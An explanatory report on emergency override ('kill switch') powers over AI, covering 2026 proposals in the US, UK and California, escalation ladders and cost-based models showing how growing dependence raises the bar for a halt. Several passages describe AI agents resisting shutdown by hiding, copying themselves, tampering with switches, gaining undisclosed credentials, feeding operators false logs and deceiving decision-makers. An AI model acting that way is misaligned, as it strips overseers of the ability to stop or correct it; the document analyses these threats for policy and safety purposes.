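# Why emergency override powers may become unusable as dependence on AI systems grows

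## What are emergency override powers over AI systems?

An emergency override is a power to stop or suspend an artificial intelligence (AI) system in an emergency, even against the wishes of its operator or users. Legislators and newspapers mostly call it a "kill switch". Heavy industry has long had such switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn hazardous. In 2026, members of the US Congress, British parliamentarians and the governor of California all proposed versions for AI.

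The holder of an override is the person or body entitled to use it. A halt stops all or part of the system's operation, temporarily or permanently. For example, an office manager may have the right to shut down her company's email server if she suspects a break-in. She is the holder, and that right is the override. While the firm has ten people who mostly telephone each other, she would shut the server down at the first suspicion. Ten years later, every order and payslip goes through it and nobody has kept a list of phone numbers, so she is likely to keep waiting for more evidence, even though she has the same right and can shut the server down in the same way. She began with usable authority, meaning an override that its holder could and would exercise when the danger warranted it. Her authority may now be only nominal, meaning that it exists on paper whether or not she would ever act on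 it.

Her office's dependence on the system grew. Dependence is the extent to which important functions would fail or worsen if the system stopped. The halting cost rose with it. This is all the harm that a halt itself does, from its start until service resumes or a substitute takes over. A fallback is whatever can take over a function in the meantime, in this case the lost telephone list.

### What can be switched off

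A commercial AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that runs on chips in data centres. Running the model is called inference. People and programs reach the model over the internet through accounts. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, so it also holds credentials, the passwords and access tokens that let it into other systems. A halt can target any of these parts, and the number of other people who depend on each part varies greatly.

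Feldgoise and colleagues describe intervention levels, which range from the hardware and buildings to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party with technical control over intervention at that level, who need not be the developer or owner of the AI system. Both narrow and blunt actions are possible at each level. For example, an intervention owner at the network level can temporarily block a single address or cut the connections between many, and one at the physical level can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The damage a halt would do depends more on the breadth of the action than on its level, since broader actions cause more collateral damage.

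The right action depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercially available model, it may be enough to filter his internet address or restrict his access. If an agent has escaped its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge, stopping it may require several broader actions at once and coordination among more parties. According to CSET, before giving an order an official has to find out where the incident originates, what the least disruptive mechanism for stopping it is, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how anyone will check that it worked.

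*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, instead arranges the possible responses on a six-rung ladder of escalation. The last column below is an inference from what each action disconnects and does not appear in the paper.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
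| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Nobody |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or revocation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about | Whoever relied on the agent's work |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control | Every customer of the model |
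| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time | Every tenant of the building, AI user or not |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the building's operator | One missed path keeps the system online, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested | The same tenants, and perhaps others on shared routes |
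| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent reaches computers abroad | The same tenants, and perhaps neighbours on the same supply |

A power cut comes last because the white paper considers it "the least precise and costliest" response. But a higher rung does not always affect more users. Rung 4 cuts off everyone whose work runs in one building, whereas rung 3 cuts off everyone who uses the model, wherever they are. For an experimental agent that a single firm runs, shutting down the model is less disruptive. For a model on which thousands of companies rely, it could easily cost more than losing one data centre, because a provider with several sites can shift work between them. Ranking the rungs by how precisely they stop one rogue agent can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the cost of halting,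 and the two rankings diverge as dependence grows.

The top rung, cutting off an AI system's electricity, is also weak. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently do this both quickly and legally to stop an escaped system. They would first have to find the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the large training centres. Data centres might also keep running on on-site backup power, as they did in two recent events that cut their grid connection. If private firms refuse to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with cutting grid power as a fallback at best.

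The white paper gives a deliberately modest example in which a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, creates extra credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. Revoking credentials fails because no complete list of them exists, and the developer cannot shut down the model because the licence left it no operational control over that copy. Hardly anyone depends on this agent, so stopping it at the data centre would mainly disrupt the other tenants. Stopping a system that does a hospital's work would disrupt the hospital itself.

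### The powers proposed in 2026

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after the AI company OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order.

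The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial offerings are exempt, and the department would revise the definitions every year. Under the original figures, the mid-sized firm in the Brown illustration would probably not be covered. The bill might well cover the developer that licensed out the model, but that developer cannot control the licensed copy.

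Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider a graduated framework for responding to credible risks. The steps are throttling (slowing the model's output, or limiting access or computing power), disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. The drafters evidently saw this risk but left the department to weigh it.

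*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, summarises the duty as a capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". But the bill's required capabilities don't include throttling, which appears only in the framework that the Secretary must consider. An order could probably still demand throttling, since orders need only be "proportionate" and the list of actions they "may include" looks open-ended.

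To give an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
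- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Loss of control is a broad category that includes a system altering its own safety restrictions without authorisation, even if nobody has been harmed. But a forecast of catastrophe, however well founded, would not be enough for an order, because something must already have happened.

A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm the halt, which the department then audits. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Ordinary violations carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency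 provisions up to $20 million a day. The $20 million penalty is about fifteen times the daily AI revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold, but less than a day's AI revenue for a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its AI systems. A very large company could therefore afford to disobey for a while, at least until the Attorney General went to court.

The bill is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. In August, Lieu called for its passage within the year (Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still counted it among the proposals.

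California is considering an emergency shutoff for AI models, but its September 2026 executive order does not yet require one and does not appear to give anyone the power to use one. Governor Gavin Newsom issued the order on 18 September, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order tells the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up recent AI oversight laws, according to *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). It also asks experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers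 and listed an emergency shutoff for frontier models, the most capable ones, among the "proposals under consideration".

In Britain, the dispute concerns an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) and sponsored by eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of relevant network and information systems, and that this compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or of severe, large-scale harm to human life. Once a compromise had begun, the minister could therefore act on expected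 harm, which is a lower bar than requiring ten deaths. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and rehearse regularly.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June. The idea then came back in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones called such powers a "vital safety net" (quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September, when the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). It argued that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if the same systems remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report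 reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This argument concerns the reach of the powers rather than what Britain would lose by switching AI off, although the Cabinet Office's phrase could be read either way.

The refusal was also narrower than it sounds. A week earlier, the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) included a government amendment that would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using, remove or disable a supplier's goods or services if their use could endanger national security. The amendment does not mention AI, but its wording looks broad enough to cover an AI service. Under such an order, a customer such as an electricity company would stop using the model, but the model itself would keep running.

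In October ministers tabled a further amendment, meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents occur (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes an October clause that gives the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, a principle that does not itself give ministers the power to shut one down (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

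None of these proposals was in force when an order was issued against the AI company Anthropic's models in June 2026, so there are other legal ways to halt AI systems.

### Why a halt may fail

A halt can fail because nobody can carry it out, because the AI system resists it, or because whoever holds the override power will not order it. This report is about the third case.

Inability covers the obstacles in the Brown study (missing inventories, backup generators and untested legal powers) and the British worry about models that run abroad. Resistance means that the system works against the halt, for instance by hiding, copying itself elsewhere or tampering with the switch. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of resistance, since agents in testing may be able to get round monitoring, and agents have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about. Better engineering and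 clearer law could help with both problems, but people might still be too afraid to use a working switch.

Colgan and colleagues expect that before anyone cuts the power to an AI system, earlier steps will have failed in one of four ways. Two of these are failures of will or judgement. The developer may be unwilling to act because of commercial or legal concerns, or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that the system has crossed the threshold for shutdown. These failures can overlap with resistance by the system, since a capable system could cause either one by persuading or deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. But both can also happen without a hostile system, if the company is worried about the consequences of acting or the warning signs are ambiguous.

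The legal texts do little about this. Under the American bill, the Secretary "may" order a halt, the fines apply to companies, and a report to Congress is required only after an order. Sobel's amendment would likewise require a minister who shut down a data centre to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, but would require no explanation from a minister who saw the same evidence and left the system running.

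## Why would dependence stop anyone from using them?

Since at least 1980, long before AI systems were important enough for this to be a practical concern, writers on technology have argued that dependence makes a technology hard to control or stop. Some claim that a halt would become unthinkable, while others claim only that it would become harder to order, which is much easier to establish.

### How the argument developed

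Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He quoted a passage that had troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years.

Kaczynski imagines machines that do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let machines make one decision after another because the machines' decisions bring better results, without either deliberately handing over power or having it seized. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans to make intelligently. By then people cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

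Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, but Joy "saw some merit in the reasoning". When Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with robots, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In Kaczynski's passage, this gradualness is the problem because no single step gives anyone a reason to stop.

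Twenty years before Joy's essay, the British scholar David Collingridge described a similar trap for technology in general, which he called the dilemma of control (*The Social Control of Technology*, 1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, anyone could have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. The harms are now easy to see, but they are hard to undo because other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change with it.

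If Kaczynski is right, an emergency override won't solve Collingridge's dilemma about steering a technology over years. Society could let AI spread, watch what happens, and keep the override until evidence shows it is needed, but using it would become more disruptive during the same years in which that evidence accumulates.

Croy thinks the dilemma is too stark. He argues that most technologies are neither wholly unpredictable nor already beyond control, and that reliable prediction comes by degrees. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a petrol car in 1908. For AI, this suggests a period in which the holder of an override power knows enough to order a halt and the disruption would still be tolerable. Its length depends on how fast the evidence improves and how fast the disruption from a halt grows.

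Dependence also gives more people a reason to oppose a halt. If a bank that is too big to fail closed, its depositors, borrowers and employees would all suffer, and an AI system on which people have built businesses or daily routines is in a similar position. The claim that "we can always switch it off" becomes less true as the people endangered by the system and the people who would lose from a halt become separate groups.

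Competition helps explain why nobody avoids the dependence. A firm that keeps slow human decision-makers loses ground to one that replaces them with AI, and once AI sets the pace of a market, other firms need it to keep up. Armed forces face the same pressure, since a military that gave up automated defences could be outmatched. Meanwhile, the people who used to do the work retire or forget how to do it.

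More recent statements of the argument are cautious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They call this outcome "not inevitable", since independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested procedures can all make an interruption less disruptive. They also list six factors that affect the capacity to intervene, including dependence and fallback capacity, but don't specify how these combine.

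Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. But he said the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even in simple cases, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. This problem can arise even if society as a whole doesn't depend on AI. A company could hesitate to suspend a chatbot on which nobody's life depends, simply because its customers might leave.

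### The premises

Together, these statements amount to an argument with six premises:

1. An AI system has a working override, and the holder knows how to use it.
2. People and organisations give the system one function after another, because it performs them better or more cheaply and because rivals who do the same gain ground.
3. Fallbacks decay in the meantime, since few organisations pay to maintain what they never use. The halting cost therefore rises.
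4. Evidence that the system is dangerous arrives gradually, and is still uncertain when the holder has to decide.
5. The holder orders a halt only if the harm it can expect to avert exceeds the halting cost.
6. The harm that a halt could avert grows more slowly than the halting cost.

If all six hold, the holder needs stronger and stronger evidence before ordering a halt. Eventually the holder may need more evidence than anyone could supply, and the override would then exist in name only.

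The claim that fallbacks decay is empirical, and it will hold more for some organisations than for others. The claim that holders weigh the harm an override would prevent against the harm it would cause is an idealisation, because real officials also think about their careers. The sixth premise gets the least attention. Neither Kaczynski nor Vermeer mentions it, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the other five alone.

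### When is a halt worth its cost?

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for this kind of decision, the "cost-loss" model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. Suppose a road manager can pay a cost C to grit the roads, or suffer a loss L if ice forms on untreated ones. Over many nights, gritting saves money if the probability of ice is greater than C/L.

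A halt needs one more quantity, because it may fail or come too late. Let p be the probability that the system will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, H the harm from that catastrophe, and C the halting cost. Let e be the chance that a halt averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If the holder does nothing, the expected loss is pH. If the holder orders a halt, the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)H, which is the halting cost plus the harm from catastrophes that happen anyway. The halt is the cheaper choice when

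p > C / (eH)

The right-hand side is the halting threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which a halt is worth its cost.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a catastrophe would do $2,000 billion of harm and that a halt has a 60% chance of averting it. If the system is certain to cause the catastrophe, halting it has an expected benefit of $1,200 billion. A halt that costs $10 billion is justified if the probability that the system will cause the catastrophe is above 0.83%. If the halt costs $300 billion, the threshold rises to 25%. If it costs $1,500 billion, the threshold is 125%, which no probability can reach, so no evidence could justify a halt.

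Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose that one system in a thousand is on course for catastrophe, and that a detector catches 95% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and the detector flags 95 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, are therefore correct. At that probability, an alarm justifies a halt only if the halt costs less than about $104 billion. A second alarm from an independent detector of the same quality would raise the probability to 90%, but two detectors that rely on the same logs may well be wrong about the same systems.

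| Halting cost | Halting threshold | Is one alarm enough? | Are two independent alarms enough? | Smallest harm worth a halt if catastrophe is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 0.83% | Yes | Yes | $17bn |
| $104bn | 8.7% | Only just | Yes | $173bn |
| $300bn | 25% | No | Yes | $500bn |
| $1,500bn | 125% | No | No | $2,500bn |

A holder who follows this rule will refuse to order a halt whatever the evidence only if C is at least as large as eH, here $1,200 billion. At any lower cost, dependence raises the threshold, but strong enough evidence would still justify a halt. Kaczynski's claim that a halt would be "suicide" is therefore very strong, because it implies that the halt would do as much damage as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe could end civilisation, this is hard to believe unless the halt would end it too. If H were ten times larger, at $20,000 billion, even the $1,500 billion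 halt would be worth ordering at a probability of 12.5%.

As dependence grows, an override first becomes useless against moderate dangers. The last column of the table gives C/e, the smallest harm that would justify a halt even if the holder were certain it was coming. If a halt costs $300 billion, no harm below $500 billion justifies one. The American bill would allow an order after an incident that does $100 million of economic damage. If the holder expects another $100 million of damage and a halt has a 60% chance of preventing it, a halt that costs more than $60 million isn't worth ordering. A widely used model could easily meet the legal test for a shutdown while the Secretary sensibly declined to order one.

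The threshold also depends on how H changes. If C grows tenfold from $10 billion to $100 billion, and H grows tenfold from $2,000 billion to $20,000 billion, the threshold is still 0.83%. This could happen if the danger comes from the functions the system performs, because an AI system that runs more hospitals and power stations costs more to stop but can also do more harm if it goes wrong. If the danger is instead that criminals will use a model to attack people who have nothing to do with it, the harm depends on the model's abilities. When more hospitals use the model for their records, the halting cost rises but this harm doesn't. I expect dependence to weaken overrides most against this kind of misuse, and less against failures in the services that depend on the system.

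Some people will object to deciding whether to halt an AI system by comparing the expected harms. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and possibly irreversible harm. The principle is a good answer to an official who refuses to act without proof. It helps less if a halt would itself kill hospital patients, because halting and not halting then both risk grave and irreversible harm, and somebody still has to compare them.

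### What is it worth to wait?

The rule above offers only two choices, to halt now or never. In practice a holder can also wait for better evidence, and economists who study investment have shown that the ability to wait is valuable. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, these economists have found that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns.

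Using the same invented figures, suppose that one alarm has sounded, so that p is 8.7%, and that a halt would cost $80 billion. Halting at once has an expected net benefit of about $24 billion. If the holder first consults a second independent detector, and halts only if it also raises the alarm, the expected net benefit is about $92 billion, because the holder will usually avoid a pointless halt. Hesitation after one alarm may therefore be good judgement.

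This calculation assumes that nothing changes during the wait. Waiting loses its advantage if the chance that a halt works falls from 60% to below about 19%, or if the cost of halting rises above roughly $816 billion. Over a few hours, the cost will barely change, but the chance of success might fall sharply. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the extreme case, in which an AI agent takes an irreversible step instantly, so a halt helps only if it comes before that step. If monitoring and intervention cannot change how likely the step is, they cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the only remedy is to make the dangerous action unavailable to the agent beforehand. This model fits an irrevocable payment better than a hacking campaign that lasts for weeks, during which a late halt could still prevent some of the damage.

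Climate economists face the same choice on a longer timescale. In the climate model in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is favoured if they learn slowly and the risk of sudden tipping is high. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares earlier and later pauses in AI development, during which safety researchers can catch up. Roughly, a later pause is better only if the extra protection it provides afterwards outweighs the protection lost while waiting for it.

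The choice also depends on which of the two mistakes the holder can undo. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, summarises a 1974 result by the economists Arrow and Fisher that keeping the ability to choose differently later has extra value when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. While few people depend on a system, this favours halting, because the operator can restart the system tomorrow but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Once many people depend on it, the halt may also do permanent damage, since patients may die or firms may go bankrupt before service resumes. Dependence therefore weakens the case for halting first and investigating afterwards, even if p stays the same.

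Waiting is valuable only if the holder can still act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from the investment literature that an option requires a credible right and a meaningful decision about whether to use it. A holder who waits a week for a second test probably still has both. But short delays that may each look reasonable can add up to five years, during which the cost of halting climbs from $80 billion to $1,300 billion. By then the holder has neither, because the cost has passed the $1,200 billion limit and no test result could justify a halt.

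### Blame and rivals

So far C and H have stood for harm to everyone, but the person who orders a halt experiences these harms differently. A halt has visible victims who know who cut off their service, while a catastrophe that was prevented has no victims.

In the example with one alarm, the holder should order a halt if it costs less than $104 billion. But about 91 of every 100 such alarms are false. In another three or four cases the catastrophe happens despite the halt, which leaves about five in which the halt averts it. An official who follows the rule perfectly will therefore look wrong about 95 times in 100, and even in the other five the public may never learn what would have happened without the halt. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, made the related point to Hall that people would have to decide when to pull the lever,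 potentially before they had all the information.

Suppose the public blames the holder for the whole halting cost but credits the holder with only a tenth of the harm averted. The holder's threshold is then ten times too high. At a halting cost of $10 billion, the threshold is 8.3% instead of 0.83%, so a single alarm is barely enough. Above $120 billion, the holder will never order a halt, although one could still be worthwhile for society at up to $1,200 billion. If we measure dependence by halting cost, the override therefore becomes nominal at a tenth of the level at which halting stops being worthwhile for society.

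Fear of blame can also make the holder halt too early. A holder who ignores an alarm before a catastrophe may take all the blame, and one who fears that more than complaints about lost service will halt too readily. Which fear is stronger probably depends on whether anyone finds out about the ignored alarm. The American bill and Sobel's amendment discourage halting, since they call for an explanation only after a shutdown.

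A little extra reluctance may be wise even for a holder who cares only about the public. Roulston and Smith (2004) added "crying wolf" to the forecasters' cost-loss model by assuming that people comply less with warnings after more false alarms. The best threshold for issuing a warning can then be higher than C/L. An order backed by daily fines is harder to ignore than a storm warning, but a minister who had ordered several apparently needless halts could lose the support of Parliament, or the power itself.

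Competition also discourages companies and countries from using an override. Druzin and colleagues describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each has reason to continue whatever the others do. They conclude that it is "impossible to unilaterally apply the brakes". They are writing about the race to build more capable systems, where a pause can last for months. A short emergency halt gives rivals less time to pull ahead, so "impossible" is too strong for an override, but the pressure to keep running is similar.

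Rivals can raise C and lower e. Suppose a firm faces a direct halting cost of $10 billion and would lose another $50 billion in business to a competitor that kept running. The lost business raises its threshold from 0.83% to 5%. If the competitor's system poses the same danger, a halt by one firm also does less to prevent the catastrophe. If that cuts e from 60% to 30%, the threshold doubles to 10%. The British debate mixed these two effects. The government's objection that dangerous models would remain available abroad is about e. The remark quoted in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is closer to a fear of falling behind the United States, which would add to C.

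However, a rival that keeps running can reduce the harm a halt does to society, because customers can switch to it quickly. The $50 billion in lost business is mostly a transfer from one company to another. A company that holds its own override will count the lost sales as a cost, whereas a government should count the rival as a substitute that makes the halt less harmful. This is one reason to expect a company to be slower than a government to halt the same system, provided that the rival's system is safe. Rival countries have no common government to take that wider view.

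### What happens when human control becomes more expensive?

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) simulated a related decision in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* A supervisor can have a human direct a project with AI assistance, or let an AI agent work alone. Each error makes further errors more likely, so errors tend to cluster, but human checking weakens this effect. The supervisor balances the quality of the project against risk, the running costs of each arrangement and a fee for every handover between them. A learning algorithm searches for the best policy.

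The model covers ordinary supervision, not emergency stops. Control passes at a random moment, at a rate the supervisor chooses, whereas the researchers note that a critical incident may require an immediate override. The results also come from a simulation, with costs the researchers chose. They are still useful here because the simulated supervisor has no career to protect and no fear of blame, so neither can explain its behavior.

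Human control still declined sharply as it became more expensive. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it cut the share of time under human control from 76.0% to 13.7% in runs that began with the AI in charge, and from 99.6% to 19.1% in runs that began with a human in charge. Errors became more frequent, rising from about 5.1 to 6.2 per run when the AI began in charge, and the final quality of the work fell. The supervisor accepted this because more human control would have cost too much.

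Greater danger had the opposite effect. When Yan and colleagues made errors 50% more contagious but kept the cost of human operation high, the share of time under human control in the AI-first runs recovered from 13.7% to 64.0%. This resembles the case in which H grows along with C, and it suggests that high costs alone don't stop a supervisor from intervening.

Doubling the handover fee reduced human control slightly in the AI-first runs, from 46.4% to 43.0%, but raised it from 58.4% to 82.5% in the human-first runs. The small change in the AI-first runs deserves little weight, since halving the fee also reduced human control slightly. But the gap between the two starting points grew from 12 percentage points to almost 40, although the costs and dangers were the same in both. When handovers are expensive, whoever is already in charge tends to stay there. An organisation that lets AI take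 over a function may therefore find it too expensive to take back, even if it would never have chosen to hand it over at the current level of risk.

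## How does reliance on AI raise the cost of halting it?

Halting an AI system becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it, which can happen in four ways. Organisations lose the staff, software or suppliers that could replace the system. Their remaining staff lose the skill to work without it. Many organisations settle on one provider, so a single halt disrupts all of them. Engineers also connect other systems to it, and these stop when it stops.

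A rough formula shows how the mechanisms combine. Suppose that a halt cuts off N organisations, that the halted function is worth v a day to each, that their fallbacks deliver a fraction f of that value, and that full service returns after T days. The halting cost is then about

C = N × v × (1 − f) × T × m

where m is 1 if nothing else stops and 2 if every halted function stops another of equal value. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 organisations use AI for a function worth $1 million a day to each, and that ten providers share these customers equally. An official halts one provider. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it. As before, the last column assumes that the holder is certain the harm is coming and that a halt has a 60% chance of averting it.

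| Change | Halting cost | Smallest harm worth a halt |
|---|---|---|
| None: fallbacks deliver 80% of the value, and service returns in 5 days | $100m | $167m |
| Substitutes disappear, so service takes 30 days to return | $600m | $1bn |
| Skills fade, so fallbacks deliver only 50% | $1.5bn | $2.5bn |
| All 1,000 organisations move to the halted provider | $15bn | $25bn |
| Each halted function stops another of equal value | $30bn | $50bn |

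No single change raises the cost of a halt more than tenfold, but together they raise it 300-fold. A 2.5% chance of a catastrophe that would do $2 trillion of harm would still justify a halt, so one alarm from the detector described earlier would be enough. But the override is no longer worth using against dangers that would do between $167 million and $50 billion of harm.

The formula treats each day of a halt as equally harmful, which is rarely true. A hospital can postpone routine scans for a day with little harm, but not for a month. A long halt may therefore do far more harm per day than a short one, and T matters more than the formula implies.

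### How do substitutes disappear?

Organisations usually lose their fallbacks gradually. At first, an organisation runs the AI system alongside the staff and software that did the work before, so it can halt the system with little disruption. Then it stops replacing people who leave, because the system covers their work. It cancels the licence for the old software, whose maker may later stop supporting it. New recruits learn only the new procedure. After a few years, restoring the old way of working means hiring and training staff and buying software all at once, during an emergency in which other organisations want the same people.

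Breast cancer screening shows how much extra work halting an AI system could create. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, with screening in which AI helped decide whether one or two should. AI-supported screening cut the reading workload by 44.3% and found a similar number of cancers. If a screening service cut its reading staff by the same proportion, returning to double reading would require the remaining staff to do about 80% more readings, so the service would have lost its fallback.

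Another AI provider is often the easiest substitute. Cheng Qiang, an accounting professor at Singapore Management University, says in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) that large financial institutions use several AI tools, so the fear that one tool's failure would shut down the market is unwarranted. But customers don't always switch at once. For *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 AI and cloud outages and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs compete to profit from small price differences. The creation of new trading programs fell by about a third during hours when OpenAI's developer services were disrupted, even though rival coding tools existed.

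Rival providers may also lack the capacity to serve all of a halted model's users. Wu attributes 19% of disruptions with a stated cause to overloaded capacity, though this is only a rough guide because providers gave no cause in 95% of their reports. A halt that sent a large provider's customers to its competitors could cause more overloads. Moving customers to an older version of the halted model would avoid this surge, but the older version may share the flaw that prompted the halt.

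### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Fallbacks that rely on people are only as good as those people's unaided work. The best-known evidence that AI weakens unaided work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI.

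After only three months of using AI, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4%. If AI use caused the drop, they missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per thousand. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was not randomised, though, and patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower once AI had been introduced (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation or a trend over time could still explain some of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

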